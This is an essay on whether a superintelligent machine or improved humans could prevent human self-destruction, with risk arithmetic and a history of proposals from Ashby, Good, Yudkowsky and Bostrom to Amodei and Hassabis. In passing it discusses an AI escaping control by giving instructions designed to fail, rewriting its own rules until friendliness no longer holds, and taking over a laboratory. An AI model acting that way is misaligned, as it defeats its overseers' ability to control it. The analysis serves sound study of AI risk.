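# Whether superhuman AI is the only way to prevent human self-destruction, or whether smarter and more moral people could do it

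## What the question asks, and how risk adds up over time

Humanity acquired the means to destroy itself in the mid-twentieth century, when the United States and the Soviet Union built large nuclear arsenals. Since the 1950s, a number of scientists and philosophers have argued that people will not manage such powers safely forever. Some have concluded that only a superhuman mind, most likely a machine, can prevent a disaster. Others would change people through better education, by strengthening their moral motives with drugs or genetic changes, or by raising their intelligence. Still others would leave people as they are and rely on laws, treaties and surveillance.

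The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped shape early American nuclear strategy, stated the problem in his 1955 essay "Can We Survive Technology?", which the physicist Nielsen (2024) quotes at length in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*. Von Neumann thought that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to separate them, so no general cure exists. He held that we can specify only the human qualities required: "patience, flexibility, intelligence". He may not have expected those qualities to be enough. The philosopher Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, repeats a report that von Neumann thought it absolutely certain that a nuclear war would come and kill everyone.

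### The main terms

A superintelligence is an intellect that far surpasses the best human minds in practically every field. Nielsen similarly defines a superintelligent machine as one that can rapidly learn to perform far better than an intelligent human at nearly all intellectual tasks, leaving aside those, such as noughts and crosses, where people already play about as well as anyone could. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used "the Singularity" to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the very rapid change he expected to follow. He listed four routes to it: superhumanly intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. On the last route, people would bring about the Singularity by becoming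 intelligent enough themselves. Most people who hope superintelligence will save humanity still have a machine in mind, partly because of the "intelligence explosion" that I. J. Good described in 1965, in which machines that can design better machines quickly leave human intelligence behind.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of what humanity could become. A world war fought with conventional weapons would not qualify on Bostrom's account, because humanity could eventually recover. Philosophers still dispute the exact boundary. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks among other things whether to define the loss in terms of potential or expected value.

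Cognitive enhancement is any means of improving human thinking. *Cognitive enhancement and authenticity* uses a definition from Bostrom and Anders Sandberg that includes ordinary education as well as drugs and brain-computer interfaces. Healthy people already take stimulants such as methylphenidate and modafinil in the hope of concentrating better. Genetic changes remain a more distant prospect, according to *Cognitive gene enhancements and the capitalist meritocracy*.

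Moral education is the teaching, example and practice by which families, schools and religions pass on moral habits. Moral enhancement is a wider idea with several meanings. *Moral Enhancement* defines it as causing ourselves to have morally better motives, rather than making ourselves more virtuous, more praiseworthy or better behaved. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, the philosophers Persson and Savulescu (2016) define moral bioenhancement as the pursuit of the same end by biomedical means. Humanity's survival ultimately depends on behaviour, so a person who is too lazy to release a plague keeps others as safe as someone who refrains out of love.

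### The premises of the necessity claim

The necessity claim is the claim that humanity will destroy itself unless it builds a superintelligence. Anyone who offers it as a reason to build one needs four premises:

1. Without a great change, humanity will destroy itself.
2. No change in people or institutions is large, fast and widespread enough to prevent this.
3. A superintelligence would be able to prevent it.
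4. The superintelligence would not itself destroy humanity.

Strictly, the claim is true if humanity is headed for ruin and every human remedy would fail. It could therefore be true and still offer no hope, since a superintelligence might fail to prevent the ruin or might cause it. Vinge counted the physical extinction of the human race among the possible results of the Singularity. Bostrom listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the ways the world could end. In his example, a machine told to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked.

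The forecast of ruin is uncertain. Nielsen expects that, under existing institutions, someone will one day discover a "recipe for ruin", meaning a simple and inexpensive procedure that would let a person or small group of typical education and resources do catastrophic damage to humanity. He offers this as an opinion and adds that nobody knows of such a recipe today. The claim that no human remedy would work is even harder to establish, because it has to rule out every combination of measures as well as each measure alone. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, support only part of that claim. They judge that traditional moral education is probably not enough to keep people from wiping out life on Earth, and conclude that humanity should seek moral bioenhancement.

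### How yearly risk accumulates

Let *r* be the chance of an existential catastrophe in any one year, and suppose that it stays constant. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − *r*, and the chance of getting through *T* years in a row is

(1 − *r*)^*T*.

If the risk of self-destruction is 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a century. At 1% a year, the chance is about 37%. Over a thousand years, it falls to about 37% at the lower rate and less than 1 in 20,000 at the higher rate. Any constant risk, however small, drives the chance of survival towards zero if it lasts long enough, so a remedy that only holds the risk steady can postpone self-destruction but not prevent it indefinitely.

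Risk adds up differently if it falls over time. Suppose the yearly risk starts at 1% and halves every ten years. The risks then add up to a finite total, and the chance of surviving forever is about 82%. Permanent safety therefore requires the danger to keep shrinking fast enough, but doesn't require anyone to eliminate it all at once.

The formula fits what Bostrom calls state risks, which last as long as the world stays in a certain condition. A step risk, such as the danger of the transition to superintelligence, is added to the sum only once.

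Nobody knows the value of *r*, and the historical record is only limited evidence about it. Humanity has survived 81 years since the first atomic bomb. The chance of doing so was about 92% at a risk of 0.1% a year and about 44% at 1% a year, so survival was only about twice as likely at the lower rate. Survival is stronger evidence against a rate of 5%, at which the chance of reaching 2026 was less than 2%. Even this inference needs care, because no one would be alive to record the opposite result. Humanity cannot find the rate by experiment either. Bostrom points out that people learned to manage fires, epidemics and car accidents by trial and error, but an existential catastrophe gives no opportunity to learn from the error.

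### Leaders, rare individuals and everyone else

How much a change in people would reduce *r* depends on who might do the damage. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) distinguishes several ways technology could devastate a world with weak policing and weak global governance. It defines devastation as something short of extinction: the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. A remedy would have to do very different things in three of these cases.

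In one scenario, a few leaders command large arsenals. The superpowers held some 70,000 nuclear warheads at the peak in 1986. If striking first gives a decisive advantage, fear of the other side's strike can push even leaders who aren't wicked into starting a war. Bostrom thinks better motives could help a good deal in this case, since only a few powerful states would have to become more peaceful. He says the standoff would be far less alarming if the parties regarded each other as Finland and Sweden do. Few people would need to change, but they would have to include the leaders on every side and their successors. Kinder citizens would help only by choosing kinder governments or restraining the ones they had.

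In another scenario, the weapons are cheap and the danger comes from rare individuals or small groups. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would use a world-destroying power if they had it, even at great harm to themselves. The usual example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that sought nuclear and biological weapons in the 1990s. Much of Persson and Savulescu's case depends on such people. As their critic John Harris summarizes it in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, people who wish to do harm on a large scale may be extremely rare, but there will always be a few among billions. Making people kinder on average does little to reduce this danger unless it also changes those few.

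Harm can also come from many people's ordinary conduct, as with greenhouse gases. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it some fraction of a year's income, but devastates civilization if half the world's population takes it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1% might be enough to tempt half of humanity. If people became altruistic enough that it took 2% instead of 1%, the change would prevent disaster only if the saving fell between 1% and 2%. A remedy for this kind of harm has to reach a very large number of people, but it can fail with a few thousand of them as long as the total who take the action stays below the critical level.

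Accidents are a different problem, because people with good motives can still make technical mistakes. Before the American Castle Bravo test of 1954, physicists calculated that a thermonuclear bomb would yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. They had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute to the yield. A better understanding of the physics might have prevented the error.

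### A million people who could each destroy the world

The case of rare individuals sets the most severe test for any plan to improve people, and simple arithmetic shows how severe. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019) models it with two quantities: *E*, the number of people able to end civilization, and *P*, the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. The chance of surviving *T* years is then

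(1 − *P*)^(*E* × *T*).

At present *E* is about two, for the leaders with the largest nuclear arsenals. Biotechnology could raise it to a million.

Suppose that it does, and that each of the million has a one-in-a-million chance a year of destroying the world. We should then expect an average of one attack a year. The chance of getting through a year without an attack is about 37%, and the chance of getting through a century without one is practically zero. Now suppose that a programme of schooling, drugs or anything else makes a share of the million completely harmless and leaves the rest unchanged.

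| Share reformed | People still dangerous | Expected attacks per year | Chance of surviving a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 1 | Practically nil |
| 90% | 100,000 | 0.1 | About 1 in 22,000 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 0.01 | About 37% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 0.001 | About 90% |
| 99.99% | 100 | 0.0001 | About 99% |

A programme that worked perfectly on 99% of people would be unprecedented in education or medicine, but humanity would still probably perish within the century. To reach a 90% chance of survival, the programme must reform about 99.9% of people. A treatment that reduced everyone's chance of attacking to a thousandth of its original level would work equally well, because the yearly danger depends on *E* multiplied by *P*. This agrees with the 2019 model, in which a million people with such power would each need a yearly chance of using it below one in a billion.

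The example assumes that all million people are equally dangerous, but real people vary. If the thousand whom the programme missed were ten times as dangerous as the average, the chance of surviving the century would drop from 90% back to 37%. Any voluntary programme seems likely to miss the more dangerous people, because someone who hopes to end the world has little reason to enrol in a course of moral improvement. Uneven danger can also help, if others can recognise the dangerous people. Ćirković, replying to Bostrom, proposes to shrink the apocalyptic residual through deradicalization and deprogramming, which would concentrate the effort on relatively few people. Bostrom grants that screening laboratory staff more closely could make a real difference during the first years of a dangerous biotechnology, while only specialists can use it.

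He is much more doubtful about wider changes of motive. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from widely available weapons by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive such a weapon would be. A single attacker might be able to kill a million people, a hundred million, or everyone, so the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Halving the residual saves the world only if that number falls between the residual's old size and its new one, which is a narrow part of the range. The table also shows little benefit at its upper end, where survival is hopeless with either a million dangerous people or half a million. Halving helps more at the lower end, where going from 1,000 to 500 raises the chance of surviving a century from about 90% to 95%.

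Several partly effective measures could together achieve the thousandfold reduction. If moral reform removed nine in ten would-be attackers, the police caught nine in ten of the rest, and vaccines or other defences defeated nine in ten of the remaining attacks, one in a thousand would succeed, provided the three measures failed independently. This is the main reason the weakness of each human remedy alone does not prove that only superhuman AI could prevent human self-destruction.

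### What to ask of each proposal

Anyone proposing superhuman AI or smarter and more moral people as the solution therefore has to say both how large the effect would be and how many people it must reach. The answers depend on the source of danger. A modest change in most people might be enough to control emissions, but it would do almost nothing about a doomsday cult.

How soon a proposal can take effect also matters. Suppose the yearly risk is 1% and a remedy would lower it to 0.1%. If the remedy arrives after ten years, humanity has about an 83% chance of surviving the century. If it arrives after fifty, the chance is about 58%. A method that has to wait for children to grow up and take charge of governments and laboratories leaves humanity facing the higher risk in the meantime, even if it eventually works perfectly.

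The proposal might also make destruction easier. An enhancement that halved people's willingness to attack but tripled the number able to do so would raise the danger by half. Some people hope that brain-computer interfaces and other ways of augmenting intelligence will protect humanity against a hostile superintelligence, but Nielsen thinks they may also create new risks of misuse. Persson and Savulescu have the same worry about cognitive enhancement in general, because they think it is easier to harm than to benefit. Harris objects that holding back cognitive enhancement until moral enhancement is ready would delay life-saving progress. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, add that the delay would threaten the development of moral enhancement too.

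## Build a superhuman machine before disaster strikes: the proposal from 1956 to 2026

In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, the British psychiatrist Ashby (1956) wrote that we had built a civilization beyond our understanding and that it was "getting out of hand". He thought our first instinct is to look for a Napoleon or an Archimedes to take charge, but he gave up on smarter people as a remedy. He cited a chart of adult IQ scores, with very few people above 150 and nobody above 200, and concluded that human intellect is as limited as human muscle.

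The Romans doubtless prized exceptionally strong slaves and may have thought of breeding stronger ones, but the great gain in power came much later, when James Watt's engine used the energy in coal. A workman in Ashby's day could command a thousand horsepower, although his own muscles supplied about a tenth of one. Ashby estimated that a machine that amplified intelligence by the same ratio would give its user an IQ of a million.

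The chart is weaker evidence than he supposed. The psychologist David Wechsler, whose scores Ashby used, set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15. If scores follow a bell curve, fewer than one person in ten billion would exceed 200, so finding no such person would be unsurprising whether or not the human brain has reached a limit.

### Ashby's selection machine

Ashby treated intelligence as the selection of right answers from possible ones. Producing possible answers is easy, because any random process will eventually produce all of them. He calculated that colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air spell out a coded version of a short equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. A child who scribbles symbols at random will sometimes write a correct equation, and becomes a mathematician by learning to leave out the wrong ones. Governments face a similar task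 when they look for a way to run a country that keeps everyone fed and avoids wars.

One objection is that a machine can select only what its designer built it to select, so it can never outdo him. Ashby answered with the example of a factory stoker. A medieval engineer might have said that no machine can deliver more work than a man puts into it, yet one man shovelling coal can keep a whole factory running. He uses a little energy to lift the coal into the furnace, and the coal releases far more when it burns. Neither stage violates the conservation of energy. Ashby proposed splitting selection into two stages in the same way, so that a small choice sets off a larger one.

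Suppose a man needs a plumber and knows of only two, Brown and Green. Choosing among *N* equally likely options takes log₂ *N* bits of selection, so he selects one bit when he decides on Green. His secretary then looks up Green's number in a directory of 50,000, which takes log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits, because she has to pick the same plumber out of a much larger set. Similarly, a designer can choose a goal and leave a machine to make the larger selection of how to reach it.

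Ashby imagined asking the machine for a society that would remain stable with fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and an income of more than £500 a year for every family. Engineers would connect the machine to the real economy, and it would keep forcing changes until all three conditions held. He had already built a small device on this principle, the homeostat. Whenever its four needles left their central positions, it tried settings from a random list of about 300,000 until the needles came back and stayed. Ashby had not worked out beforehand which settings would succeed.

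A real economy has too many possible settings to try them all. With a thousand quantities to set and a hundred possible values for each, there are 100^1000 combinations. If the machine could settle each quantity separately, it would need only 100,000 trials, which would take a little over a day at one trial a second. Ashby thought that social and economic problems can often be split into parts and solved separately like this, though he admitted that nobody had explored the question adequately.

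The telephone example works because the secretary knows what her employer wants. Ashby's three conditions for a good society omit much more of what people want. A country where almost everyone had died could have few unemployed, few violent crimes and a good income for each remaining family, so nothing in the conditions would lead his machine to reject it. As the second stage becomes more powerful, the outcome depends more on a small choice people make at the start.

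The homeostat also learns by trying things and abandoning those that fail, which humanity cannot do with an existential catastrophe. Ashby did suggest searching in a model first, as the astronomers Le Verrier and Adams did when they found Neptune with pencil and paper. The safety of the result then depends on how good the model is. The physicists who planned the Castle Bravo nuclear test relied on a model that underestimated the bomb's yield.

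### Good's last invention

Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that we should expect them to take control (recorded in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing to break German codes during the Second World War, wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. It would lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He thought the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings.

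Six years later, Good (1965) began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He defined this as a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. He reasoned that, because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Human intelligence would soon be far behind, and people would never need to invent anything else.

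Good's famous opening sentence needs a supporting argument, but his abstract moves straight from human survival to a theory of how the brain works. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the documentary filmmaker Barrat thinks that Good had the nuclear arms race, war and pollution in mind, and that he had seen machines help to save the world during his war work. The comparison is only partly helpful, because the wartime code-breaking machines helped people who already agreed about what they wanted. A machine that worked out how to end an arms race would also have to get rival governments to accept its answer, or have the power to impose it.

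In a 1962 essay, Good had listed some new problems that intelligent machines would cause. They would cause overpopulation by eliminating diseases, and the robots they designed would put people out of work. He thought the machines would need to make useful political and economic suggestions to compensate for these problems. On this view, building superhuman machines would create part of the need for their advice.

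Good argued that the machine would be the last necessary invention only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat points out that later writers often leave out this condition. It is hard to use as a safeguard, because a machine trying to escape could give instructions designed to fail. People would need some other way to tell whether the machine was docile before they could rely on its advice.

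Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, and humanity has survived the 61 years since he said that its survival depended on building one early. His argument did not depend on the date he predicted, but if "early" meant within a few decades, his claim about survival was false.

Good later changed his mind about survival. In 1998, when he was 82 and about to receive an award as a computer pioneer, he wrote a short account of his life in the third person. He recalled the first sentence of his 1965 paper and said he now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought people could not stop the machines from taking over because of international competition, and added, "He thinks we are lemmings." Barrat found the account among papers that Good's assistant had kept.

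The philosopher Gray (2023), in *The human era is ending*, explains the reversal differently. He says Good came to see that machines would rewrite their own programs until the rules that made them friendly no longer held. The passage that Barrat and Gray both quote mentions only competition. Competition alone is enough to defeat the 1965 proposal, because a government that expects a rival to build an ultraintelligent machine first has a reason to switch on its own before anyone knows whether it is docile. Good gave up the hope that people would meet his condition that the machine be docile, but he did not take back his view that humanity was in danger or that an intelligence explosion was possible.

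### Yudkowsky's race against nanotechnology

The most detailed plan for carrying out the proposal came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was about twenty and had no university post. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed building a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a human being but could redesign itself repeatedly, each time using the intelligence it had gained. His target date was 2010, and preferably 2005, because he expected armies to use molecular nanotechnology, the hoped-for ability to build machines atom by atom, for weapons that could wipe out the human race.

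In an appendix on what he called navigation, Yudkowsky explained how he chose between possible futures. In principle, one estimates the probability of each future given a certain action, multiplies it by the value of that future, and adds up the results. One action might give a 30% chance of nanotechnological war and a 50% chance of the Singularity, while another might change these to 20% and 45%. The choice depends on how far each action shifts the probabilities and how much better one future is than another. Yudkowsky never did this arithmetic with real figures. He thought estimates within a factor of ten were enough, and that anyone who needed more precision was using the wrong method.

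He found the deadlines by estimating when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and none of the others came first.

| Technology | Yudkowsky's estimate | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology | 2010 or earlier (even odds) | Not achieved |
| Adults re-engineered for greater rationality | 2015 | Not achieved |
| AI able to bring about the Singularity | 2020 | Not achieved, though AI does part of AI research |
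| Headbands that join mind and computer to raise intelligence | 2020 | Not achieved |
| People modified as children begin to contribute | 2030 | Date not reached |
| Uploading (running a scanned human brain on a computer) | 2040 | Date not reached |

On these dates, AI would come too late to forestall nanotechnology, and some enhanced humans would arrive five years before it. The dates alone were therefore no reason to put AI first, but Yudkowsky also asked how far people could bring each one forward. He thought that AI was easy to invest in and relatively easy to speed up. Uploading was expected thirty years after nanotechnology and would be much harder to speed up. Yudkowsky (1999) gave a further reason in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading*, an exchange with another enthusiast. Researchers facing a hostile government could try to run an AI secretly on a network of home computers, but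 brain surgery requires a hospital, scanners and a specialized laboratory.

In the same exchange, he explained why he feared nanotechnology so much. He guessed that once it existed, military versions would follow within three months, while shields against even accidental runaway machines would take a year. He expected no shield at all against the military kind. He thought that nuclear weapons have built-in limitations that helped keep the Cold War from becoming a nuclear war, and that nanotechnological weapons would lack them. But he admitted that he found it hard to picture the specific steps by which society would collapse.

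Yudkowsky gave little attention to human remedies. One of his rules was "Don't meddle", meaning that nobody should get sidetracked into problems of sociology or politics. He thought a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, who would face the same race between AI and nanotechnology ten or fifty years later. He wrote that life as we know it would end either when we blew ourselves up or when we invented better minds.

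Yudkowsky was relaxed about what those minds would be like. "I don't think we can afford to be picky, at all," he wrote about the kind of Singularity humanity would get. While Good had wanted a machine docile enough to explain how to control it, Yudkowsky hoped that the finished machine would be too intelligent for anyone to control, and that any dangerous stage on the way would pass too quickly to matter. He relied on the idea that an AI, unlike a weapon, can have a conscience.

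His forecasts of both the machine and the disaster were wrong. *The next 100 months*, a timeline he wrote in October 1999, described a seed AI that would start running on 8 January 2008, begin to rewrite itself wholesale at nine in the morning and take over a small nanotechnology laboratory an hour later. In another early message, quoted in *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, he gave humanity at most a 30% chance of survival and expected nanotechnological war before 2015. By 2010, the institute he had helped to found no longer offered a date. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) wrote that the institute did not know exactly when an intelligence explosion would occur.

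The mistaken prediction about nanotechnology damaged the plan more than the mistaken prediction about AI. A late machine would still have been useful against a danger that was also late. But the plan accepted almost any kind of superintelligence because a worse technology was supposedly about to arrive, and it wasn't. If a programmer had met the 2005 target, humanity would have risked an uncontrollable machine to escape a war that never happened.

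### One success in place of universal reform

Yudkowsky (2006) put safety first in his draft of the chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, which was published in 2008. He now argued that the obvious path to catastrophe is mistakenly believing that a machine will be friendly, and that not knowing how to build a friendly AI is not deadly in itself, as long as researchers know that they don't know. He compared researchers who assemble a working program without understanding it to alchemists, who knew why they wanted gold but had no good reason to think their recipe would produce it.

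He wrote that possible designs for a mind are far more varied than human minds, and that any two AIs might differ more from each other than a person does from a petunia. This is a reason to doubt his earlier hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would develop a conscience by itself. Human kindness comes with a brain that evolution shaped, and a machine need not have anything similar.

Yudkowsky still wanted to build the machine, and he gave a better reason than a race against nanotechnology. Some strategies for reducing risk need only a local effort, others need a majority to cooperate, and others need everyone to cooperate, because a single defector can ruin the result. If the first mind to cross a certain threshold of intelligence decides what happens afterwards, people need to build a friendly AI only once, in one place. Yudkowsky thought it much easier to raise a hundred million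 dollars than to push through a global political change.

If a million people could each destroy the world, moral reform would have to reach nearly all of them. A friendly superintelligence would not have to reform any of them if it could find and stop each attack, which is the strongest reason to prefer it to moral reform. But the local strategy requires someone to get the machine right at the first attempt, before anyone else builds one to a lower standard. Yudkowsky called this a technical challenge of extreme difficulty. If the first developer has no decisive advantage, the strategy again depends on what most developers do.

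He also concluded that, other things being equal, humanity should face AI before nanotechnology. A friendly AI should help people deal with nanotechnology, or with nearly any other danger. Nanotechnology would supply more computing power, which would make an AI easier to build but no easier to make friendly. This argument assumes that people succeed in making the AI friendly. If they are much more likely to fail now than later, facing AI first could be the worse choice.

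Yudkowsky ranked AI above human enhancement again, though with less confidence. He compared turning an ordinary brain into a superhuman one to enlarging a bird to the size of a Boeing 747, and thought it would be easier to build the aircraft. The brain did not evolve for people to modify it, and small changes in its chemistry can cause madness. An enhanced person might also be malicious, and clever enough to build a self-improving AI. He expected biological enhancement to take too long and regulators to refuse permission for experiments. But he said that some method of enhancement might prove easier, safer and powerful enough to matter, in which case he might switch jobs.

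He has since reversed his opinion of the race. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All*, he called for an end to AI development, and he now puts his hope in enhanced humans. He thinks making superhuman intelligence safe enough not to kill everyone could easily take thirty years, and that there would be no chance to learn from a failed first attempt.

### What AI developers say now

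Good wrote that human survival depends on building a superhuman machine. Estep, a present-day defender of the idea, argues more cautiously that we may need advanced AI to save us. Estep's claim is easier to believe, but it gives less reason to hurry. It supports keeping the option open and learning how to build the machine safely.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, comes closer to the original argument. In a 2025 interview, he said that solving the world's problems would take an enormous improvement either in human behaviour, with less selfishness and short-term thinking, or in technology. He did not expect people to improve that much soon, so he looked to AI. This directly answers whether better people could do the job, but it presents better behaviour and better technology as alternatives when they may depend on each other. AI could help to provide clean energy, medicines and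 water even if people remained as selfish as they are now. But its effect on the danger of war would depend partly on how governments used it, and so on the behaviour that Hassabis did not expect to improve enough soon.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, begins *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) with a scene from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask an alien civilization how it survived its technological adolescence without destroying itself. Yudkowsky once wanted AI to get humanity through that period, but Amodei sees powerful AI as the test humanity has to pass. He worries about machines that pursue their own aims, individuals who use AI to make biological weapons, and governments that use it to seize power. He believes people can overcome these dangers if they act carefully.

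Amodei nevertheless thinks it unrealistic to stop AI or slow it down very much, because others would continue if one company or country gave up. His reason for continuing is the same one that made Good despair in 1998. It may justify a careful developer staying in the race, if the developer's presence makes the outcome safer, but it doesn't support the claim that humanity would destroy itself without a superhuman machine.

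In an earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei predicted that AI would bring huge gains in medicine but saw no strong reason to think it would favour democracy and peace in the same way. The claim that only superhuman AI can prevent human self-destruction depends on AI being able to prevent the particular disasters people are heading for, and curing diseases would not eliminate weapons. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought that an AI smarter than humans could help to avert nuclear risks in the long term, but did not explain how.

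Hassabis and Amodei both have a commercial interest in AI, which is a reason to check their arguments carefully. But their warnings run against that interest and shouldn't be dismissed because of it. In 2023, both signed a short statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Good explained how one machine could lead to a better one, but an explosion also requires each improvement to come sooner after the last. Suppose each generation of machines does research *s* times as fast as the one before, while each improvement takes *d* times as much work to find as the previous one. Each generation then takes *d*/*s* times as long to arrive as the last.

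If *s* is 2, *d* is 1.5 and the first generation takes a year, the next takes nine months and the one after that less than seven. The total never exceeds four years, however many generations follow, so progress would accelerate until it reached some physical limit. If *s* is 1.5 and *d* is 2, each generation takes longer than the last, so progress slows even though every machine is better than its predecessor. Yudkowsky and colleagues recognized both effects in 2010 and expected *s* to be larger than *d*, partly because humans are the first species able to build a technological civilization and may be the least intelligent that could.

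Until recently, nobody could test even the first half of this argument, that machines can design machines, but machines now do some of that work.

How much this speeds up research depends on how much work is left for people, because the slowest parts of a job come to determine its pace. If AI did half of the work instantly and left the rest unchanged, research would go only twice as fast. To make research ten times as fast, AI would have to do 90% of the work instantly.

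Choosing well what to try could be one of the parts that stay slow. Computing power is limited, so researchers must pick a few promising experiments from very many possible ones. This is selection in Ashby's sense, and a machine that did it badly would waste much of the time it saved elsewhere.

Handing work to machines raises *s*, the gain in research speed, but an explosion depends equally on *d*, the rate at which further improvements become harder to find. Developers are also spending more on computing power and staff, so even a clear acceleration in AI progress would not prove that AI had caused it. Machines can help design better machines, as Good supposed, but it remains open whether each improvement will speed up the next enough to cause an explosion.

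The answer may come soon. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Amodei wrote in early 2026 that AI might be only a year or two away from building its successors without human help.

A rapid intelligence explosion would make it more plausible that the machine could prevent disaster, because it could overtake other dangerous technologies before people learned to use them. But the explosion would also create such technologies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a century of technological progress within a few years, including new weapons of mass destruction. A rapid explosion would also leave very little time to find out whether the machine was docile.

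Some who expect superintelligence soon therefore want governments to hold it back. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China delay superintelligence, which would have arrived in 2030, until 2040. The group recommends this course but does not predict it. To follow it, the two governments would have to restrain the competition that Good thought nobody could stop.

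## Build now or wait: whether a superhuman machine would lower the total risk

The ten-year delay that the AI Futures Project recommends would give researchers more time to make superintelligence safe. It would also leave humanity exposed for ten more years to nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and any other danger that a superintelligence might have removed. The delay would lower the total risk only if the extra safety work reduced risk by more than the longer exposure added.

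### The ordering argument

Like Yudkowsky, Bostrom wanted superintelligence to arrive before nanotechnology. He argued in 2002 that nobody could reliably stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but people could influence the order in which technologies arrive. He thought an early superintelligence could advise governments and shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive nanotechnology and a working defence. He expected humanity to face the dangers of superintelligence "at some point no matter what".

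Suppose that superintelligence and nanotechnology each have a 10% chance of destroying humanity, and that a superintelligence that turns out well removes the danger from nanotechnology. If superintelligence comes first, humanity has a 90% chance of survival. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both dangers, so its chance is 81%.

The argument assumes that superintelligence is unavoidable. If people could avoid building it forever, they would face only nanotechnology and would again have a 90% chance of survival. Like Yudkowsky's version, the argument can also fail if an early machine is much more dangerous than a late one. If a rushed machine had a 20% chance of killing everyone and a later one had a 5% chance, facing nanotechnology first would be safer, with an 85.5% chance of survival against 80%.

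In 2002, Bostrom ranked the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, putting the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and badly programmed superintelligence fourth. The ordering argument is strongest if a ranking like this is right, because superintelligence would then remove a larger danger than it creates.

### State risks and step risks

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes state risks, which grow the longer a situation lasts, from step risks, which come from making a particular transition. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of a large asteroid, which is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 unless someone learns to deflect it. This is a reason to end a state risk as soon as possible. Waiting doesn't automatically change a step risk, but it helps if people use the time to prepare.

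According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, by 2014 he thought the state risk of the world before superintelligence was low compared with the step risk of creating it. This was a large part of his reason for not welcoming faster progress in computer hardware. The guide mentions a counterargument from the "Great Filter", the idea that something prevents almost all planets from producing a civilization visible from afar. If that obstacle lies ahead of us, it is unlikely to be a machine that kills its makers, because the machine could still spread through space. The absence of visible civilizations might therefore suggest that the other dangers are larger than Bostrom supposed. But the obstacle may equally lie in our past, for instance in the origin of life.

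Dangers don't always fit one category. Nuclear arsenals are a state risk because they endanger people for as long as they exist, although building them was a step. Superintelligence could also become a state risk if many companies kept launching new superhuman systems, since each launch might go wrong.

### The build-or-wait calculation

Let *p*(now) be the chance that a superintelligence launched today would cause an existential catastrophe, and *p*(later) the chance if people launch it after *D* more years of preparation. Let *r* be the yearly risk from everything else. Then the chance of survival is

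1 − *p*(now) if people build now, and

(1 − *r*)^*D* × (1 − *p*(later)) if they wait.

Suppose that fifty years of work would cut the risk of extinction from launching a superhuman machine from 10% to 5%. Building now gives a 90% chance of survival. Waiting gives 90.4% if the other dangers amount to 0.1% a year, but only about 86% if they amount to 0.2%. The two choices are equal at about 0.108% a year, and nobody can measure the risk of human extinction that precisely.

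This calculation assumes that humanity is completely safe once it survives the launch. If some yearly risk remains, the machine helps less and there is less reason to hurry. For example, if the other dangers amount to 0.2% a year and a successful superintelligence would only halve them, building now gives an 81.4% chance of surviving a century and waiting fifty years gives 81.8%, so waiting is again better. If the machine did nothing about the other dangers, waiting would be better whenever the delay made the launch any safer. A high yearly risk therefore justifies haste only if the machine would remove enough of it.

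*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some new threats will arrive before anyone has an aligned superintelligence to deal with them, and that the people who control a superintelligence might use it to take over. A machine that obeyed a tyrant perfectly could still cause an existential catastrophe, so *p* has to account for how its owners behave.

### What published forecasts imply

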